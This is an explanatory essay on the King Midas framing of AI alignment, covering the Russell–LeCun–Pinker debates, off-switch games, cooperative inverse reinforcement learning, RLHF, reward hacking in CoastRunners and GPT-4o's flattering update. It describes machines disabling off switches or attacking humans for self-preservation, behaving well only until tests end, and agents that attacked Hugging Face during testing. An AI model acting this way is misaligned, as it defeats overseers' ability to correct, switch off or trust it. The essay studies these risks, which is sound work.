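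The example supports both men. Able engineers chose a bad objective for a very powerful system, so the mistake does not require stupidity. They also noticed and changed it, as LeCun said they would, and the ranking software did not prevent this. Russell gives another example of the same pattern. Image-labelling programs were designed to minimise the total number of errors, which treats every error as equally bad, until Google's photo software labelled Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and his friend as gorillas.

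Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked in the debate why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. Adding constraints afterwards is a good remedy as long as people can see the harm, survive it and change the machine. LeCun assumed that people could always change the machine, but Soares could not find a way to design his broom so that they could.

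### Asking for less

Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun first replied that "once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears," and you can then turn it off. This is a good point, but it doesn't address the time before the coffee arrives. It also assumes that the robot and its owner agree on when the job is done, an assumption that failed in the cauldron example.

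Perhaps the designers could penalize effort. Suppose the broom begins with a 10% doubt that the cauldron is full, and each check halves the doubt. With no penalty, it never stops checking. If the penalty is 0.01 points per check, the first three checks are worth making, because they raise the expected score by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The fourth would add only about 0.006, so the broom stops with a doubt of 1.25%.

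That solves the problem in the example, but the penalty has to measure what people care about, and effort is only a proxy for that. Locking Mickey out of the workshop takes only a turn of a key. If it removes a 5% risk that he will interfere, the broom gains more than the 0.01 points it loses for the effort. A fixed target has a similar flaw. A broom that accepted any plan with a 99% chance of success would not need to choose the most extreme plan, but it still could.

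Soares raised a different difficulty. A system with a modest overall task may contain parts with less modest aims, such as a component that tries to make the best possible use of memory. He still thought developers should begin with modest goals rather than try to solve the whole of morality first, but he complained that nobody yet knew how to write down "don't try too hard".

Some people would go further and give the machine no goals at all. Russell replies in his slides that "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel", but this is more a slogan than an argument. A machine that acts still has to choose between actions somehow, and removing its written objective does not make those choices good. But a machine that people use as a tool may not need an objective about the state of the world. A route planner, for example, can list the ways to the airport and leave the choice to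 the user.

In the 2020 conversation, Pinker accepted that an optimiser empowered to pursue generic goals "by any means" would be dangerous, and defended "building tools that solve specific problems" instead. As advice to engineers, this is probably the best of the replies, because it avoids the danger by not building such an optimiser. It is less convincing as a prediction. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and customers buy them because they don't want to specify each step. Even if most developers follow the advice, one who ignores it may be enough to cause the problem.

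### Leaving out the survival instinct

LeCun's debate with Russell had started with *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. They argued that people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in humans. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Among other intelligent animals, they noted, female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, and AI systems have no such history. They concluded that even in the worst case, robots "will remain under our command".

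This is close to what Pinker had written in 2014, and MIRI's reply to him applies here too, since the worry is about aims that a machine adopts as means to an end. On Facebook, Russell formalized his coffee example as a toy Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. The model also includes a human, who may switch the agent off with some small probability p, and a button that switches off the human.

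If the coffee is worth 1, the agent expects a value of 1 if it presses the button and 1 − p if it doesn't. So it presses the button, even when p is one in a million. The model contains no hatred, fear or love of power. Russell wrote that LeCun could not address the point "because it's a simple mathematical observation".

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best plan. He argued that unless the robot is all-powerful, people will retaliate or will have built other robots to protect them. An all-powerful robot, he said, could put a force field around its off switch instead. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the answer most people would look for. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his own example, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

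Suppose we add to the example a chance q that attacking the human stops the robot from getting the coffee, perhaps because the neighbours come running. The robot's expected reward is then 1 − q if it attacks and 1 − p if it does not, so it attacks only when q is smaller than p. If the chance of being switched off is 1% and q is 5%, it leaves the human alone. The disagreement was over q, which Russell set to zero and Zador thought would be large in the real world.

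Russell is therefore right on the narrow point that leaving out a survival instinct does not remove a machine's reasons for protecting itself, and the article by LeCun and Zador does not answer it. But his example doesn't show how often an attack would help a real machine achieve its objective. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the debate had noticed this. He thought they should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it, given the objectives it is likely to have.

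LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. He gave the orangutans as evidence, although orangutans do not plan far enough ahead to be a good test. He proposed building a second machine whose only job is to stop the first, and claimed that it would win "every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones, but he offered no evidence that they always do. Bengio took Russell's objection to be that the guard machines might have their own faulty objectives, and weapons as well. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines.

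Bengio, trying to summarise, wondered whether the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's values right, and Russell might not be. That seems a little too kind to both sides, since none of them had given a way to estimate the probability. LeCun ended by saying that without even a hint of a design for such machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", which was a fairer remark in 2019 than it would be now. The Next Web put the quotation at the top of its report, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019).

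### A machine that would know what you meant

By 2018 Pinker had extended his argument against fears of power-hungry robots to cover the problem of objectives. *Enlightenment Now*, his book of that year, addresses the robots first, and the extract published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots* mocks the idea of intelligence as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion". An essay he published in 2019 restates the case and refers to the value-alignment problem and King Midas by name.

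Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), called the Midas scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains, yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He wrote that weighing conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means.

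Pinker's two complaints need different answers, because one is about the machine and the other is about the engineers.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied, much as Bostrom had in *Superintelligence*, that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but they are "none of its concern". He wrote that a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to addresses that are divisible by 17 as it gets better. People, too, can understand what others want without caring about it. A good confidence trickster, for example, is more dangerous because he knows exactly what his victims want.

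The Midas argument does not require the machine to misunderstand anyone, so Pinker was wrong to say that it depends on blunders. He could still refuse to call such a machine intelligent, but that would not make it any safer. In his conversation with Russell, he did call an optimiser with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell suggested that they stop using the word, which was sensible, especially since he had himself called the paperclip machine's decisions "just plain dumb" in 2015.

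Pinker's point still has some force, however. If a machine already knows what people mean, its designers might be able to make "do what the speaker means" its objective instead of trying to write the meaning out. This is more plausible now than when Russell and Pinker were arguing, because today's language models infer intentions from ordinary sentences rather well. Having that knowledge available would help the designers a great deal, but they would still have to make the machine act on it, which knowledge alone does not ensure.

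Pinker also objected that real engineers never give a machine just one goal. A car gets people from A to B quickly, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring", because any set of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures once the designer has decided how to trade them off. The family's preferences about toys and tidiness, for example, combined into one score. Such a ranking can be wrong however many goals go into it.

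The catalytic converter is an awkward example for Pinker because Americans had been buying cars for more than seventy years before it became standard equipment in the mid-1970s, and in all that time clean air was not part of the design. It also partly supports him, because people did notice the omission and governments made manufacturers correct it.

### Would the engineers test it first?

The distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it does not answer Pinker's complaint about the engineers, because a test can reveal a bad objective whether the machine is ignorant of what people want or indifferent to it. If a robot cooks the cat in the manufacturer's test kitchen, the manufacturer can cancel the launch without knowing what the robot understood about cats.

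Pinker had evidence that this kind of caution works. By his figures, deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accidents and changed their designs. He thought people who write about runaway AI ignore this and imagine that "one morning engineers will hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

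Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which is what he was doing. This is a good answer to the suggestion that such warnings waste talent, since Pinker was counting on the results of warnings while discouraging people from giving them. Russell also mentioned Chernobyl and Fukushima, which show that safety cultures sometimes fail, but Pinker had never claimed that they always succeed.

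Russell's other reply was that a test can cover very little. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic fault. (Russell said the fault was in multiplication, but the famous one was in division.) Engineers can at least say exactly what a correct division is. To test a very capable machine in the same way, they would have to simulate the world and every way the machine could use it, and then decide whether people would be pleased with the result. The Pentium is a slightly odd example, though, because users found the fault and Intel replaced the chips, which Pinker could have cited in support of his own view.

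The tidy robot from the living room troubles him more, because it would pass any test its makers ran behind a locked front door. Testing a machine without the power that makes it dangerous reveals little about the danger, but giving it that power for a test could cause real harm.

The distinction between knowing and caring also limits what testing can show. A machine that understands what its testers want but has a different goal has a reason to behave well until they have finished. Passing the test then shows only that the machine knew the right answers. This problem doesn't arise with cars or bridges, and it is the main reason Pinker's accident figures may not carry over to very capable machines.

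Russell did not really answer Pinker's other argument. The scenarios assume that engineers cannot foresee what the machine will do because the world is too complicated. But the machine has to act in the same complicated world, among the same unpredictable people, and can learn about it only by trial and error. Pinker concluded that the complexity that makes a machine hard to test also makes it unlikely to outwit everybody. This is a strong argument against stories in which a takeover goes perfectly at the first attempt, but a weaker one against ordinary large-scale harm, since Facebook's software affected billions of people without having to predict the world.

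Russell eventually conceded more to Pinker than his book might suggest. He told him that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get some early warnings. They would then either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe. This is essentially Pinker's argument about feedback from accidents. They still disagreed about whether it would happen without special effort, and Russell seems to have the better case there, because warnings are only useful if somebody is looking for them.

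Pinker's testing argument is the best reason given in these exchanges to expect that most bad objectives will be found before they do great damage. It depends on the failures appearing during the test and on the test containing the machine. The second condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested.

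## How did the framing lead to machines that learn what people want?

Adding terms to an objective, capping it and testing it are all ways to improve an objective that a person has written down. Russell proposed instead that if nobody can say in full what people want, the objective should not be written down, and the machine should treat it as unknown and learn about it from what people do.

The King Midas framing was only partly responsible for this change of design. Russell had helped to invent the main technique before the framing appeared.

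### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a numerical reward for what happens at each step and learns to behave in ways that collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour seems to maximise. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, presented the problem at a conference on learning theory. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for solving it.

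They wanted machines to pick up skills by watching experts, and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They did not list preventing a disaster among the uses. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and singing birds. By 2004 roboticists had a reason closer to Russell's later one. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng pointed out that for a task such as driving, it may be difficult to write down exactly how to trade off everything a driver cares about. Parr's course slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), make the same point by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Robotics researchers were therefore avoiding handwritten objectives ten years before Russell's first Edge comment, mostly because such objectives were hard to write.

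The main difficulty with IRL is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman makes coffee at seven every morning. A reward of 1 for drinking coffee would explain this, but so would a reward of 1,000, or a reward for hearing the grinder. Even a reward of zero for everything would fit, because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it makes every way of behaving equally good. Watching her for another year won't help if she does the same thing every day. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These rules pick out a usable reward, but it may not be the right one.

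This matters more in the Midas case than in the coffee case. Before his wish, Midas had never had to choose between gold and bread. A machine that watched him run his kingdom could have inferred that he liked both, but not how much gold he would give up to keep eating. A preference that never affects a choice can't be inferred from behaviour, so Russell's orange sky is as much of a problem for IRL as for someone writing a list of what people want.

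Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) offered a partial remedy in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People forget to mention preferences that the world already satisfies, so the researchers had the robot infer them from the state of the world. If a vase is still intact in a busy hallway, for example, people have probably been walking around it. This method could help with vases, but not with the sky, because people did not arrange it.

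People also make mistakes. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding, and both explanations predict the same moves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. An observer also has to assume something about how people make mistakes in order to infer what they want from their behaviour.

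### Two players, one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, began with Wiener's warning and King Midas, and proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. It described two flaws in the simple plan of having a robot watch people, infer their reward and adopt it. The obvious flaw is that a robot that watches people who want coffee in the morning will want coffee for itself, when it ought to want them to have coffee. The less obvious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are simply doing a task well, which is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee, for example, doesn't show the robot where to find the spare supplies.

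Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. At each turn, both see the state of the world and choose an action, then see what the other did. They receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and a set of numbers θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot knows only how probable each possible θ is, and revises those probabilities as it watches the human. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward on average. Both players gain when the robot understands θ better, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

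The shared reward rules out Bostrom's machine, which knows what its makers meant but pursues something else. It does so by defining the robot's goal in a CIRL game as getting the human what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not explain how engineers could be sure of building a robot with that goal. They wrote that, unlike employees, who have desires of their own, a robot is misaligned only because of what it doesn't know.

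An example in the paper shows why acting well and teaching well can differ. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to do this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

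| What she makes | Value to her | What the robot makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot, even if its software is built on the assumption that they won't.

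They tested this on a grid. A human steers the robot for the first half of the time, then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward depends on how close the robot is to each of three or ten fixed points, and θ gives the value of each point. In the paper's illustrated example, an expert human goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. A human who acts as a teacher, taking the robot's learning into account, visits both of the good areas. Across 500 random choices of θ, the robot with a teacher lost less reward through ignorance of θ than the robot with an expert. Its estimate of θ was also more accurate, and the behaviour implied by that estimate was closer to the behaviour implied by the true θ.

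The robot also learned best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect. It learns nothing by watching if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same perfect path.

The "human" in the experiment was a program that knew exactly how the robot would interpret its actions, which the owner of a household robot will not know. The best pair of policies also requires the human and the robot to follow an agreed plan, and the paper describes programming the human in this way as "clearly infeasible in reality". The experiment therefore shows how much a good teacher could help, but it did not test whether ordinary people would teach well.

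### What a CIRL robot would have said to Midas

A CIRL robot in Bacchus's place would have treated the wish as evidence about what Midas wanted. Midas might have made the same wish whether he wanted everything he touched to turn to gold or wanted to be extremely rich and still be able to eat. But the robot would have just watched him feast with Silenus for ten days, which makes the second far more probable.

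A robot unsure what Midas wanted would have asked whether his bread should turn to gold too, since asking would have taken almost no effort and the answer could have changed what it did. If it could not ask, it could still have begun with twigs and stones, which were safe to turn to gold whether or not he meant to include food. If it had got as far as the bread, it would have seen from the king's face that he was unhappy and stopped.

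This works only if the robot's list of possible objectives includes some in which Midas cares about food. If the designers had listed only objectives that differ in how much gold he wants, the robot would have been certain from the start that bread did not matter, and would have had no reason to ask about it. Designers can still forget food, but now they would be omitting it from the list of possible objectives instead of from the objective itself. That is an improvement, because it is much easier to allow that people might care about food than to specify how much they care about it in every situation.

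Hadfield-Menell and colleagues returned to Wiener's warning at the end of their paper. They thought the best solution was "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", and instead to design machines that provably converge on the right purpose as they go along.

### Would the robot let people switch it off?

The same four authors then took up the reply that people can always switch the machine off, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Alan Turing had imagined in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell's coffee robot had a reason to prevent this, and the four researchers asked what would give a robot a reason to allow it.

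In their game, the robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off; or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the plan is for her.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave the off switch alone.

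The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision contains information. If she decided by coin toss, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. A machine with a fixed objective is always in this position. It treats a person's attempt to switch it off much as it would treat a lightning strike, as something that might interrupt the job but gives no information about whether the job is worth doing.

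Real people sometimes judge wrongly. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should not wait for a human who is wrong half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different pattern of errors, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, and this gives the robot more reason to defer on important matters. They also gave an example in which a robot shouldn't defer at all. If a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to have it show the child a big red off switch.

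This is a better answer than Soares had for his broom. He could make the broom indifferent to its suspend button, but could not give it a reason to keep the button working. Here the robot has such a reason without anyone adding a term about switches to its objective.

### A robot that is sure of itself

The robot in the example defers because it is unsure, and a robot that learns will become more certain. The table uses the same two payoffs and varies only the robot's confidence that the plan is good.

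| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | It waits only if the human errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

When the robot is 99.9% sure that the human wants its action, almost nobody is reliable enough for it to wait, and at 100% any chance of human error is enough to make it act. So the robot may lose its reason to leave its switch alone as it learns, which is a serious objection to using the game as a plan for controlling very capable machines.

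Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had several partial replies. In a footnote, they considered a robot that knows exactly what the human wants. It may still choose something she knows to be disastrous because it lacks a fact that she has. For example, it may know that she hates floods but not that there is a crack in the pipe. The robot therefore has good reason to remain unsure about its plans even after it has learned her preferences, but it has to recognise that she might know something it does not.

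They also asked designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. If the robot is right to be 99.9% sure, then a person who errs one time in a hundred would do more harm than good by intervening, and the robot is right to ignore her. But people want an off switch partly as insurance against design mistakes, including a robot that is far too sure of itself. Such a robot is the least likely to wait for a correction, even though it needs one most.

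Designers could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a company that sells robots to customers whose tastes it only partly knows. They found that extra doubt strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but eventually makes it less useful. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that made its robots safer this way would therefore sell a less useful product, and the loss would probably grow as its robots became more capable.

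The model also has a simpler limitation, which they acknowledged. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch first, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to continue.

Later work has changed the assumptions without overturning the basic result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. It describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon modelled a human who has limited rationality and loses some utility by sending messages. They again found that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain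 about what she wants. That uncertainty isn't always enough, as the example of the human who errs half the time shows.

### Taking the designer less literally

Most designers will still want to write down an objective, because it is quicker than teaching by example. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), also led by Hadfield-Menell, has the robot treat that written objective as evidence of what they want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the assumption behind this method. Designers tend to choose an objective that produces good behaviour in the environment where they train the robot, so it is good evidence of what they want there but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

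The tidy robot from the living room shows how this could help. In tests behind a locked front door, it would have put the toys away whether its makers cared only about the floor or also wanted to keep the toys. Their instruction to clear the floor therefore fits both possibilities. When the robot later finds the door open, it can calculate that throwing the toys away would score 10 points more than tidying if only the floor matters, but 70 points less if the toys matter too. It should put the toys in the cupboard unless it considers the first possibility more than seven times as likely as the second.

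Two surveys report that the method worked in its experiments. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it reduced the chance of undesirable behaviour such as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the robot became cautious in situations it had not seen before. However, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will not do much that is new. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's job easier by allowing a separate objective for each environment. The robot then combines these objectives into one estimate of what the designer wants.

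### Learning from comparisons

The method that eventually reached the public requires much less from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train machines to do tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

In their system, a person watches two video clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the total scores of two clips are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings work on much the same principle. Meanwhile, the machine practises by ordinary reinforcement learning,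 with the predicted score as its reward, and produces new clips for people to compare.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those from the true reward, which the machine was not given. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the machine did better than conventional training on a driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing. People had to keep comparing clips throughout training, or the machine could learn to exploit gaps in what the network had learned.

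The low cost was probably as important as the backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. They had cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000, which made feedback cheap enough to use with large systems.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies later used it to train chatbots. For chatbots, people compare the model's answers instead of video clips, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. By 2025, RLHF was part of the dominant recipe for AI assistants, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025).

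RLHF learns what people want, but it doesn't keep CIRL's most important safety feature, which is that the machine has a reason to ask questions or wait for permission. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the scoring network and used the disagreements between them to choose which clips to show people, but the machine maximised the average of the copies' scores. Although nobody has to write the objective down, the machine still pursues it as if it were correct. Marklund and colleagues therefore count inferring a reward from people's choices as another way to construct a proxy.

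### How much was due to Midas?

The citations in these papers help separate what the framing caused from what it only made easier to explain. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Scientific American* article and a 2016 paper on AI safety for the worry about objectives that don't match our values. They cited other people for their method, writing that their basic approach was the same as that of Riad Akrour and co-authors in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Aaron Wilson and others in 2012. They added, apparently as a connection they noticed afterwards, that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences.

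The worry about misaligned objectives seems to have motivated the work on machines that learn what people want, but the technique came from researchers who had been using ratings and comparisons to teach machines for years. Somebody would probably have scaled it up anyway, since it solved a practical problem. The framing may have affected who did so and how soon, but the citations aren't enough to establish that or to separate Russell's influence from Bostrom's.

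There is a much stronger case that the Midas framing led to CIRL and the off-switch game. Russell co-wrote both papers, and the first uses the legend to introduce the problem it defines. Even so, some of the ideas were already available. In 2014, the year Russell first used the legend, Alan Fern and co-authors described a digital assistant that has to infer its user's hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated this as a special case of CIRL. They added a human who is also a player in the game and can choose to teach the machine.

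The funding is easier to trace. The CIRL paper first appeared in June 2016, about two months before Berkeley announced its new centre, but the published version acknowledges the centre, the Future of Life Institute and the US defence research agency DARPA. The off-switch paper also acknowledges the centre and the institute, as well as Open Philanthropy. Nearly nine years later, Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledged an Open Philanthropy grant to the same centre. The institutions that had promoted value alignment were therefore funding this research from an early stage, although the acknowledgement of DARPA suggests that some of it could have been funded without them.

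### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. For years they were too hard to compute except in toy problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the assumption that the human is rational. But most studies still used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones.

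Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell, moved the problem to the building game Minecraft. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair gains a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses a point for each mistake.

A standard learning algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned in a footnote that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

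Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the human will do next. The system then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, and uses the predictions to judge them. It trained with a simulated human based partly on recordings of five people. The researchers compared it with two assistants trained to predict or imitate people, which is roughly how companies build coding assistants and chatbots.

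| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated human needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the human would do | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

It also worked with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It learned from corrections too, as a CIRL robot should learn from the king's reaction to golden bread. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

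These results are encouraging, but they do not show that assistance games are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF assistant because the method doesn't fit the game well. It is hard to say whether moving one step left is better than moving one step up. A Minecraft house is also an unusually clear goal. The plan is complete, the person can see it, and every block is either right or wrong. The assistant must work out which of a vast number of exact goals the person has, whereas Minsky's complaint was that people often have no exact goal.

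The researchers object that RLHF rewards an assistant for seeming helpful. People can mistakenly approve of a bad answer, which gives the model an incentive to deceive them. They also judge one reply at a time, which discourages the model from asking what they meant. In an assistance game, the model gains nothing by fooling the user, because its reward depends on what the user really wants.

They have sketched how this might work for chatbots but left the experiment for future work. One language model would play a user with a task, and the assistant would have to discover the task by talking to it. Another model would read a written description of the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have good reason to ask questions. But somebody would still have to write the descriptions, and the judging model would have to fill in whatever the descriptions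 left out.

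## Have trained AI systems behaved like Midas's wish?

In the legend, Midas states one wish and the god carries out his words. With a trained AI system, more than one wish is involved. The company that built the system first trained it by rewarding some kinds of behaviour and discouraging others, and a user later types a request. The tendencies the system acquired in training may match neither the request nor the reward.

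Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to repair a faulty program. During training, the company may have rewarded the assistant whenever its code passed a set of automatic tests, because a computer can check that easily. The assistant may have learned to write good code or to pass tests by any available means, and either habit could have earned much the same reward. The reward, rather than the programmer's request, corresponds to Midas's wish, because training searches for whatever increases the reward.

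A system can also learn something other than its target, even when the target is sensible. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, mentions a 2018 study of programs that learned to identify pneumonia in chest scans. The programs did so partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### The boat in the lagoon

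The best-known early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play it. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

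The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the program scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The researchers wanted the program to race, but training rewarded points, so it collected points. This is about as close to the golden touch as a real machine has come. At first, points and racing go together, as gold and welfare did in Midas's kingdom, because a boat that follows the course hits targets on the way. But a player that finds the lagoon can score there without racing. The case is weak evidence about more capable machines, because the program had no concept of a race and the researchers could have fixed the fault by rewarding progress along the course.

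Clark and Amodei suggested having the program imitate human players or having people rate its performance, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a neural network supplying the reward might assign high rewards to behaviour that matched no sensible goal. Both the suggestion and the warning became important when AI companies later used human feedback on a very large scale.

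### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday the 27th and changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

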